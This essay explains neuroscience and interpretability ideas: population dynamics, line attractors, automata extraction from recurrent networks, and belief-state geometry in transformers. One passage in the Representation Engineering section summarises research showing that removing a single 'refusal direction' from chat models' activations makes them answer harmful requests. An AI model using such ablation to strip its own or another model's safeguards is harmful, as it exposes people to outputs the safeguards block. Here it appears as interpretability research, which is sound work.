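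In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named two views of cognition after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, a physicist who built mathematical models of memory. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition works like an elaborate reflex, in which each neuron performs an operation on the signals it receives and passes the result along specific connections. On the Hopfieldian view, cognition is movement within a space of population states, or a transformation from one such space to another.

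The activity of a population of neurons can be described as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, the same kind of space as a network's activation space. *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically* (Westheimer, 2026) calls such a point the state of the nervous system. The states that belong to one activity, such as recognising an object, form a manifold, which may be a curve or a surface. Recordings usually cover a small fraction of an animal's neurons, so in practice the point is only a local state.

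In a much-studied experiment, a monkey watches a field of dots, some of which move in the same direction, and reports that direction by moving its eyes. In the Sherringtonian explanation, neurons in one visual area respond to motion and send signals to neurons in a second area, which add up these signals until the total reaches a threshold. In the Hopfieldian explanation, the evidence pushes the population's state along a direction in state space until it reaches the region for "left" or "right". Many neurons in the second area don't add up evidence individually, and the running total appears only when researchers combine their activity.

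Hopfield's own model was a network that restores damaged memories. According to *Moving boundaries* (2024), its memories are stable patterns of activity, and its behaviour amounts to minimising an energy function. Three cells are enough to show how this works. Each cell is either 1 or −1 and takes the sign of its total input. To store the pattern (1, 1, −1), we give the connection between the first two cells a weight of 1 and their connections to the third a weight of −1. If we start the network at (1, −1, −1), the second cell receives 1 from the first cell and 1 from the third. It switches to 1, which restores the pattern. The energy is

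E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₂₃s₂s₃)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the cells' values and w₁₂, w₁₃ and w₂₃ are the weights between them. The switch lowers it from 1 to −3. If the cells switch one at a time, the energy never rises, so the low points tell us where the network can settle. In a large network, this is easier than following every signal.

### The case for populations, and the case against

Barack and Krakauer preferred the Hopfieldian view, partly because they thought it better explained how thoughts can be about things. People wave both to say hello and to call for help. If only single neurons could carry meanings, they argued, the brain would need a separate circuit for every reason to make the same movement. A thought such as "snow is white" would need either its own neuron or separate neurons for "snow" and "white", and in the second case nothing would represent the whole thought.

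They also cited a memory experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures in order and later had to recognise or choose them. Researchers estimated the number of independent ways the recorded neurons' activity could vary, and found that it was lower when the monkeys made mistakes. The difference disappeared when the analysis left out neurons' responses to particular combinations of picture and task. The number of independent ways activity can vary is a property of the population, so no description of a single neuron could include it.

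The Hopfieldian view has difficulty with single neurons that have an obvious job. Grid cells, for example, are active when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places. Barack and Krakauer replied that such cells may result from how a whole population solves navigation. They put the brain's specific wiring at a second level, where it explains the population's behaviour directly and cognition only indirectly. But a Sherringtonian can accept populations too, and say that they work because of the neurons and connections in them. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) listed matters that the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate, including cell types and the mechanisms that produce the spaces.

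Both views include states and operations, so the dispute isn't simply between the two. A circuit diagram of a language model is Sherringtonian in form even if all its labels describe states. Barack and Krakauer insisted that identifying representations isn't enough without also identifying the transformations between them. They admitted that researchers could plot a path through a space of states without knowing what operation the path performs, and they called for a new theory of computation to fill that gap.

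### Robinson's hidden units

David Robinson, who studied the control of eye movements, had made a more pessimistic argument in 1992. In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, he pointed out that engineers train neural networks to control complicated systems without examining the hidden units, which would be largely uninterpretable, while neurophysiologists spend their careers examining such units in the brain. Using simple networks based on the eye-movement system, he suggested that single units become harder to interpret as the task becomes more complex. He concluded that explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile. But he also thought we can learn very little about how a system's neurons will behave from an elegant mathematical description of what the system does.

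In a published commentary, *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, Tsuda (1992) accepted much of this but thought that Robinson had neglected time. Tsuda cited neurons in the visual cortex whose preferred orientation changes during a response. A single average for such a neuron would hide part of what it encodes. Tsuda argued that dynamical systems theory could explain *how* a network processes information, because it describes the process as well as the inputs and outputs. But it could not directly explain *what* the information means, which Tsuda thought was the harder problem.

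In *Saving the baby*, written for the same journal issue, Eberhard Fetz raised similar doubts about single neurons but defended recording from them. He argued that the recordings become useful once researchers build them into a model network. There they can trace a unit's connections to find out what its activity is for, which they can only guess in an animal. Fetz also disagreed with Robinson about "rogue" cells, whose activity seems wrong for the task. Robinson thought that cells with appropriate activity outnumber them. Fetz suggested that the inappropriate parts of several rogue cells' activity might cancel, so that together the cells do something useful that a researcher would miss by examining them one at a time.

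### The law of motion

Dynamical systems theory describes a population with an equation of the form

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where x is the list of the neurons' activities, u is the input, and dx/dt is the rate at which x is changing. The function f is the law of motion. It has the same role as the transition rule τ, except that time flows continuously instead of advancing in steps.

A fixed point is a state at which f is zero, so the system stays there if nothing disturbs it. To see what happens after a small disturbance, researchers linearise the law, which means replacing f near the fixed point with its best straight-line approximation. If δ is the distance from the fixed point, then

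dδ/dt ≈ Jδ

where J is the Jacobian of f at that point. In some directions a disturbance may shrink, and in others it may grow or stay as it is. A fixed point to which the system returns from every direction is an attractor.

For a single neuron with no input, the law dx/dt = x − x³ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. A small disturbance δ grows at a rate of δ near 0 and shrinks at a rate of 2δ near 1 and −1. From 0.1, x therefore rises toward 1, and from −0.1 it falls toward −1. A network like this can choose between two options and keep that choice, but it can't store how strong the evidence was.

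For that, it needs a whole line of fixed points, called a line attractor. Two neurons that excite each other can produce one:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁ + u₂

If we add the equations, the activities cancel, so the sum x₁ + x₂ changes only when there is input. Subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ shrinks to zero when the input stops. Every state with equal activities is therefore a fixed point. The table shows the network starting from (0, 0) and receiving three brief pulses of input, with activities measured relative to a resting level.

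| Pulse | State just after | State after settling |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "right": 4 to the first neuron | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Weaker evidence for "left": −2 to the first neuron | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 1 to the first neuron and −1 to the second | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The network's position on the line records the running total of the evidence. The third pulse disturbs both neurons but has no lasting effect, because it adds nothing to the total.

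Now suppose we reduce the strength of both connections from 1 to 0.9. The sum then decays at a tenth of its value per unit of time. A snapshot of the state (1, 1) is the same in both networks, and shortly after a pulse "total evidence so far" is a good label for either. We need the law of motion f to know that one network will keep the total and the other will lose it. A proper Hopfieldian explanation therefore has to include f as well as a set of labelled states. f also covers states that the network has never reached.

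### Colour or motion?

The best-known study to use this approach, published in 2013, is by Valerio Mante, David Sussillo, Krishna Shenoy and William Newsome. Two monkeys watched moving dots that were red or green. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers. The researchers recorded from several hundred neurons in each monkey's prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions.

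The population's state responded to both motion and colour in either context, with little reduction in its response to the irrelevant one. This is surprising because one would expect the brain to filter out colour when only motion matters. To find out how a network could receive information without using it, the team trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, to do the same task.

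They analysed it with a method developed by Sussillo and Omri Barak. While holding the input constant, the method measures how fast the network's state is changing with

q(x) = ½|f(x, u)|²

The method starts from states that the network visits and adjusts each one until q is as small as possible. A state where q reaches zero is a fixed point, and one where q is small but not zero is a slow point, near which the network changes slowly. Researchers then linearise f around each of these points. In the trained network, the points lay roughly along a line in each context, as in a line attractor, with the two choices at its ends. The context determined which evidence moved the network along the line.

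A simplified version has three quantities: a decision D, a motion signal M and a colour signal C. Both signals fade after each pulse of evidence:

dM/dt = −M + motion input

dC/dt = −C + colour input

In the motion context dD/dt = M, while in the colour context dD/dt = C. The table shows the effect of a brief pulse of motion evidence.

| | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| M just after the pulse | 1 | 1 |
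| M after settling | 0 | 0 |
| D after settling | 1 | 0 |

The motion signal is identical in the two contexts, and so are the fixed points, where M and C are zero and D can have any value. Labels on all three quantities would be correct and would still not explain why the network ignores motion when the task is about colour. The explanation is in the equation for D. (A real network has only one f, but the cue is part of its input and moves it to a region where the linearised law is different.)

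### Was the irrelevant evidence suppressed after all?

Mante's team had found the directions for motion and colour by looking for activity that correlated with them. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, argued that this can pick out directions with no influence on behaviour. Their alternative describes the activities y of many neurons as a mixture of a few hidden nodes, y = Qx, and requires those nodes to form a working circuit:

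dx/dt = −x + ReLU(Wx + Vu)

W contains the connections between the nodes, and V contains the connections from the input. The method fits Q, W and V together and also requires the nodes to produce the right choices.

They first tried it on artificial networks trained on the colour and motion task. In a network with 50 units, a circuit of eight nodes accounted for 96% of the variation in activity. The circuit had two nodes for the context, four for the possible colours and directions, and two for the choices. Each context node inhibited the irrelevant evidence. The method used only the network's activity, but the researchers found similar connections in its weights. When they weakened the inhibition of colour in the motion context, colour began to influence the network's choices, as the circuit predicted.

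A decoder trained on the same network found a strong signal for irrelevant motion, much as the earlier work had. But pushing the network's activity along the decoder's direction had little effect on the network's choices, while pushing it along the circuit's motion direction shifted them. The decoder had found information that the network contained but hardly used.

Langdon and Engel then reanalysed the 2013 recordings and found that the irrelevant evidence was suppressed there too. It was less suppressed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the suppression matters for behaviour. When they refitted the model without connections between the nodes, most of the suppression disappeared from the results. Their evidence is weaker for monkeys than for artificial networks, because they couldn't test the monkeys' circuits by changing the connections. The directions they found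 also accounted for only 11% of the variation in one monkey's recorded activity and 7% in the other's.

The two accounts may be closer than they look, because Langdon and Engel also found Mante's mechanism in their own artificial networks and regard it as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. But the recordings alone don't determine the law of motion. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted prefrontal activity in monkeys equally well with two kinds of model, one in which the context changed how the neurons influenced each other and one in which it subtly changed the input that reached them.

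### Different circuits with the same dynamics

Even if we know the law of motion for a population, several circuits may be able to produce it. The line attractor needs neurons that excite each other, but suppose that each neuron instead gets half its support from itself and half from the other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + u₁

and likewise for the second neuron. The sum still changes only with input and the difference still shrinks to zero, though half as fast. All the settled states in the earlier table are the same. To tell the circuits apart, we could cut the connections between the neurons. Each neuron's activity would then fade half as fast in the second circuit as in the first.

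*A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) describes a real example, the neurons that track which way the head is pointing in many animals. In fruit flies, these cells sit in a ring, and a small "bump" of activity moves round it as the fly turns. Theorists proposed a circuit for this more than 20 years before anybody could check it. In their model, neighbouring cells excite each other and keep the bump in place, while broader inhibition prevents a second one. Two further groups of cells push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise when the fly turns. Researchers later mapped the fly's neurons and found the predicted connections.

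In mice, the population's states also form a ring, but the cells are scattered and nobody has found the circuit. Models show that inhibition between the head-direction cells and the cells that rotate the bump can produce very similar dynamics without the excitation between neighbours, so the ring doesn't identify the circuit. Langdon and colleagues consider a manifold without a circuit merely a description, because it makes no testable predictions about the effects of altering the connections. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* also notes that how much manifolds reveal about the underlying computation is contentious.

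To join the two views, Langdon and colleagues suggest looking for connections between patterns of activity instead of between single neurons. In the second version of the line attractor, both neurons receive the recurrent input ½(x₁ + x₂). This input reflects how strongly the two neurons are active together, and it reinforces that same pattern. In a large network, thousands of individually meaningless weights could together make one pattern drive another. A circuit diagram could then use patterns as its nodes, much as diagrams of language models use features.

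There is some evidence that such circuits vary less than the weights do. Langdon and Engel trained 200 artificial networks on the colour and motion task from different random starting points. The inferred circuits fell into three groups. All three used inhibition to suppress the irrelevant evidence, but two handled left and right choices unequally, so knowing the task was not enough to predict the circuit.

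Researchers can also start with the dynamics they want and calculate connections that would produce them. Pollock and Jazayeri (2020) did this in *Engineering recurrent neural networks from task-relevant manifolds and dynamics* for several kinds of dynamics, including a memory that drifts randomly round a ring. More recently, *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposed tracing routes of several steps through a network's connections. Many parallel routes look like distributed processing, and routes that meet at one node look like local processing. Tracing these routes shows which paths signals can take for any input, but not which computation the network carries out on a particular input.

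### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists have no known correct explanation of the brain to check theirs against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 family processor used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording simulated it and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The simulation let them record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

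An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one type. The researchers then removed each transistor in turn to see whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors kept all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. The other 385 each mattered for only one or two games. These transistors form parts of simple devices such as adders, which happen to matter for one game and not another, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

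Recordings were no more revealing. Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but this gave little insight into their function. Reducing the whole chip's activity to a few patterns did identify real signals, including the clock that synchronizes the chip. But none of the methods led to the explanation an engineering student would learn, in which the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and updates its registers or memory accordingly.

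One objection to comparing a brain with a microprocessor is that brains often continue to work after damage and did not evolve as tidy modules. Jonas and Kording accepted that there are large differences but thought most of them made the chip easier to study, because it is small, nothing in it is random, and researchers can do any experiment they like on it. A better objection is that neuroscientists avoid studying behaviour as complicated as a whole video game when they can. Jonas and Kording agreed that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but added that it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one function of a brain.

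The study also doesn't rule out that another analysis of activity could have worked. Someone who suspected that the chip had registers could have looked for them and then tested how each instruction changed their contents. Jonas and Kording had the complete states and all the wiring, but they lacked the vocabulary of registers and instructions, which allows a short description of the chip's transition rule.

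### Must there be a short description?

A trained network may have no such vocabulary. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that after training its knowledge is in millions of weights. They contrasted tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to avoid ever losing despite 255,168 possible games, with Go, where no short list of rules is known to give perfect play and any small number of rules always leaves much more to learn.

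They expected systems with human-like abilities to be even harder to summarise, because much of their knowledge consists of facts about the world that no general principle would let us work out, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They also rejected a popular comparison with physics, in which temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless gas atoms. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. They advised neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead.

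This argument is strong against a short description of everything a network does, but weaker against a short description of how the network uses the information it has stored. A telephone directory can't be shortened much either, but the procedure for finding a name in it takes one sentence. It is an open question how far trained networks separate procedures from facts in this way. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed for compact models where the task is simple, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Modular addition is another such task, and nobody could have worked out from the learning rule whether a network had learned the clock or the pizza algorithm.

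### Representation Engineering

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou, Long Phan and colleagues applied the Hopfieldian view to AI. They compared the search for circuits to the Sherringtonian view and proposed starting instead from the representations of whole populations. In a typical experiment, they gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They recorded the activations and found the direction along which the pairs differed most. They could then measure how far a new activation lay along this direction, or push the model towards honesty by adding the direction to its activations.

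The method uses the Hopfieldian view's space of states but much less of its dynamics. A direction for honesty gives one coordinate of the state. Like a label on a node, it doesn't show how the model computes that coordinate or what later layers do with it.

Later research has often used such directions to control a model without claiming that they explain it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. Removing one direction from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. The researchers called it the "refusal direction" for convenience, but they made no claim about what it represents and suggested that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead.

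## Automata and belief states: recovering the states together with the rule

Automata theory and the theory of prediction define a state by what can follow from it. A state defined this way comes with a transition rule, unlike a direction for honesty or refusal.

A machine reads 0s and 1s one at a time and outputs whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. After either 0110 or 101 it outputs "even", and if the same symbols follow both, its later outputs will also be the same. The two histories therefore lead to the same state. All possible histories fall into two such groups, one for even and one for odd.

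| State | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

As Kolen explains in *Fool's Gold* (1993), two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Input histories can be grouped by the same test. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite machine can do a task exactly when the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group.

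The grouping determines the rule, because the current group and the next symbol always determine the next group. Suppose two histories are in the same group, and we add a 1 to both. If some future distinguished the longer histories, then a 1 followed by that future would distinguish the original ones, and they would be in different groups. So the longer histories must share a group.

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, extends the idea to random processes. Two histories lead to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. A fair coin has only one causal state, because past flips don't change the probabilities of future ones.

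However, a network may not use this rule. We could find the parity of eight symbols by updating "even" or "odd" after each one, by combining them in pairs, or by adding them all, dividing by two and checking the remainder. All three methods correspond to the same two-state machine. That machine describes the distinctions any correct method must make, but not the order in which the method makes them.

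### Clustering the activations of recurrent networks

The machine and the method are closest in a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and applies the same function at each step:

hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here h is a list of activations and x is the input symbol. The network has a complete state and a transition rule by design, but its state can take infinitely many values. In the early 1990s, researchers trained such networks on simple languages of 0s and 1s and tried to turn them into finite-state machines. Watrous and Kuhn describe one method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

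Researchers usually ran the network on many strings, divided the activations into clusters and treated each cluster as a state. They then recorded which cluster each symbol led to from each cluster. For a parity network whose activation is always near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number, two clusters are enough.

Kolen objected that activations can be close together and still have different futures. One of his examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and keeps only the fractional part. It outputs A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3.

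| Step | Starting at 0.20 | Starting at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 (A) | 0.21 (A) |
| 1 | 0.40 (B) | 0.42 (B) |
| 2 | 0.80 (C) | 0.84 (C) |
| 3 | 0.60 (B) | 0.68 (C) |

If a method puts 0.20 and 0.21 in the same cluster, that cluster will sometimes lead to B and sometimes to C after three steps, so the extracted machine will seem random although the system isn't. Smaller clusters only delay the problem. If we start at 0.200 and 0.201, the outputs differ after seven steps. Kolen found the same behaviour in a small recurrent network. He started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of one another, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits.

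His other objection concerns the observer's choice of categories. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes down "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This gives runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. The runs can be any length, depending on the wheel's speed, so no finite-state machine can check that their lengths match. A machine with a stack can, because it can add an item for each r and remove one for each l.

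If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, there are three runs to match, and a stack is no longer enough. The same wheels now seem to belong to a more powerful class of computer. Kolen and Pollack called this the observers' paradox and concluded that a physical system's computational complexity depends partly on how somebody measures it. They cited Putnam's argument about open systems, which relies on an artificial pairing of states, but their version needs only an ordinary change of measurement.

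The paradox is less troubling for a trained classifier, because its task fixes the inputs and outputs. We only need to choose how to divide the activations in between into states. Das and Mozer dealt with this during training, by building a clustering step into the network so that discrete states would form. Kolen also accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who only wants a finite machine and will throw the network away afterwards.

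### Learning the machine from questions

A later method defines states by their futures instead of by distances between activations. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin developed in 1987 for learning a finite machine from a teacher. With the trained network as the teacher, L\* queries it about whether particular strings belong to the language and whether the machine the algorithm proposes is right.

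Suppose the network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. It rejects the empty string and accepts "1", so these two strings must lead to different states. It also accepts "10" and rejects "11", which is consistent with a 0 leaving the state unchanged and a second 1 returning it to the first state. L\* can now propose a two-state machine.

Running the network answers the first kind of question, but no finite number of strings can confirm that the proposed machine is right. Weiss and her colleagues therefore built a second machine by dividing the network's activations into regions, starting with a single region. When the two machines give different answers for a string, running the network on it shows which machine is wrong. If the L\* machine is wrong, L\* learns from the string as a counterexample. If the second machine is wrong, the method splits one of its regions. As a result, every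 state in the final machine is there because some input required it. The two machines can still give the same answers and both be wrong about the network.

In 36 of 54 experiments on networks trained to imitate small, random finite machines, the method recovered exactly the machine that the network had learned from. By contrast, dividing each activation into two intervals often produced more than 60,000 states and was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

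Weiss and colleagues also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but they soon found that it also accepted "25.net". L\* had reached 134 states when time ran out, and the machine it had built was hardly better than chance on the training examples. The network had learned something much more complicated than the pattern behind its training data.

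This largely answers Kolen's first objection, because the method distinguishes two states only when some future input reveals a difference between them. But L\* returns the smallest machine that fits the network's answers, so networks that give the same answers by different methods lead to the same machine. The extracted machine therefore gives little evidence of how the activations implement it.

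### Keeping track of a hidden state

Some data comes from a process with hidden states, such as a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between its states and emits a visible token at each step. To predict the tokens as well as possible, an observer must keep a probability for each hidden state and revise these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. Two histories that give the same belief state also give the same probabilities for the whole future, so the belief state contains everything about the past that matters for prediction, as "odd" or "even" does in the parity machine.

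Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the current belief and x is the new token. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another and emitting x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is a sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule.

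Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's most likely token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.2. The most likely token is A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. The table shows how the belief changes when an A is followed by a B.

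| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After allowing for a possible move | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Multiplied by the probability of emitting B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

If we plot every belief that Mess3 can produce as a point in a triangle, with certainty about each hidden state at a corner, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens and looked for this shape in its 64-dimensional final residual stream. Using linear regression, they found a plane in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The shape emerged gradually during training. When they matched the activations with the wrong beliefs, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

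In Mess3, the belief could be another way of storing the next-token probabilities. The researchers therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). But no single layer contained the whole pattern, and the regression found it only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

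This is strong evidence about the states, but it isn't evidence that the model applies Bayes's rule. Shai et al. say they had not yet looked for a circuit that updates the beliefs, and they cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes's rule updates the belief one token at a time, while a transformer's attention heads process all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single layer could do instead. It can start from the belief an observer would have without seeing any tokens, and then add a separate correction for each token:

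belief ≈ π + Σ (belief given only that token − π)

where π is the starting belief, here 1/3 for each state. The corrections get smaller for older tokens, because the process has had more time to move. In our version of Mess3, each step back multiplies the correction by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55. We can compare the result with the exact update.

| Tokens so far | Bayes's rule | Sum of separate corrections |
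|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| A, A | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| A, many times | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

The sum is close after two tokens but becomes overconfident after a long run of As, because each correction does not take into account the evidence from the other tokens.

The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on Mess3 and found almost exactly this rule. Attention depended mainly on how far back a token was and decreased by the predicted factor. The vectors the head copied pointed towards the three corners of the triangle, one for each token. After attention, the residual stream contained a fractal with the shape that the separate corrections predict. The MLP then stretched and compressed it into nearly the shape of the exact beliefs.

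The theory also made the less obvious prediction that some processes need more than one attention head. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability 0.4, the factor is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the corrections alternate between positive and negative. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. A transformer with one head indeed represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

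Shai's team had described the states. Piotrowski and colleagues described a rule that produces them, and only this rule predicts how many heads the model needs. Their description is still incomplete because they have no formula for what the MLP does. The predicted fractals also fit less well when the tokens carry much more or much less information about the hidden states.

### Belief states in large language models

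These transformers were small, and researchers tested them on the same processes that generated their training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

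The researchers also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the model's predictions to those the new belief implied. Random beliefs did not have this effect. But the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the intervention may have worked only because it changed those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues don't yet know whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions, and they haven't described how the models update the belief.

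*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. One model wrote text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states, and the researchers trained a second model on that text. They could read the beliefs about the variable from the second model's activations, but much of the accuracy came from recognising the current state from the text. Learning how each state limits the next added only about 0.08 to the R².

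### Following a shuffle

Permutations make it easier to compare complete algorithms, because the state is the current order of a few objects and each input changes it in a known way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the current order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. Most experiments started with Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model.

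A transformer that applied the shuffles one after another would need another layer for each one, as with the moves in Othello. It can use fewer layers by combining neighbouring shuffles first and then combining the results, which works because shuffles are associative. The table shows how far each method has got with eight shuffles, a₁ to a₈.

| After layer | One at a time | In blocks that double |
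|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁a₂ | a₇a₈ |
| 2 | a₁a₂a₃ | a₅a₆a₇a₈ |
| 3 | a₁a₂a₃a₄ | a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇a₈ |
| 7 | a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇a₈ | |

With doubling blocks, seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ = 128. The two methods' intermediate results also need different labels. In the first method, a₁a₂a₃ gives the order of the objects after three shuffles. In the second, a₅a₆a₇a₈ is the combined effect of shuffles five through eight, which isn't the order of the objects at any moment. A researcher who probed the last position only for the current order would miss this combined effect.

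Li, Guo and Andreas found two mechanisms, both of which used growing blocks. They called the first the associative algorithm. The second, the parity-associative algorithm, starts by working out whether the current order is an even or odd number of swaps from the original, which only requires counting the odd shuffles, as the two-state machine counts 1s. It then finds the rest of the answer with growing blocks.

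To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations up to a certain position, one layer at a time. If a model combines shuffles in doubling blocks, the part that must be restored should roughly double in length with each layer. The results fitted this pattern and counted against the idea that the models combine shuffles one at a time. But in some models, restoring activations in the middle layers recovered everything about the correct order except its parity. These models also differed from the others in several other ways.

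| | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the parity? | Only in the last layer, or never | From earlier layers |
| Are there attention heads that pick out odd shuffles? | None found | Yes, in early layers |
| What does the model learn first? | Parity and order together | Parity |
| What fails first on longer sequences? | Both at the same length | The order |

Both kinds of model can give the right order after 100 shuffles, so a correct label on the final state wouldn't distinguish them. The difference matters on longer sequences, where the associative models usually did better. Even the order of the training data could determine which mechanism a model learned. Li and colleagues could also influence the choice, for example by training a model on parity first, which led it to the parity-associative algorithm. They caution that the tests are necessary but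 not sufficient, so a model could pass them all and still work in some more complicated way.

### Models that track only part of the state

Parity is a rough version of the state, and some models learn only a rough version. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on several groups, including the 12 even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four. On the later parts of a sequence, one model identified the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, about what random guessing within the class would give. A linear probe could identify the class from the model's activations but did little better than chance at telling members of the same class apart.

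This model's errors were systematic because it was solving an easier task, in which the order of the shuffles doesn't matter. Rearranging the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions of such models. More training helped surprisingly little. After five million updates, a transformer trained on all the permutations of four objects still gave reliable exact answers only for the first nine shuffles.

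Recurrent networks went through other partial states on their way to the full answer. Following just one cup in a shell game shows why this is possible. If we know the cup is in place 3, we can work out where the next shuffle will take it, so its position can serve as a state for someone who updates one step at a time. But we can't combine two blocks of shuffles if we know only where each block takes a cup that starts in place 1. If the first block takes the cup to place 3, we can't tell where the second block will take it from there.

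Parity doesn't have this problem, because the parities of two blocks determine the parity of the whole. Only some partial states can be combined this way, and all the partial states that Zhang and Li found in their standard transformers were of this kind. Their recurrent networks also learned partial states that work only with step-by-step updates. When the researchers swapped the activations that stored such a state between two runs, the later predictions followed the swapped state. Here the choice of states is evidence about the rule, although it doesn't identify the circuit that carries it out.

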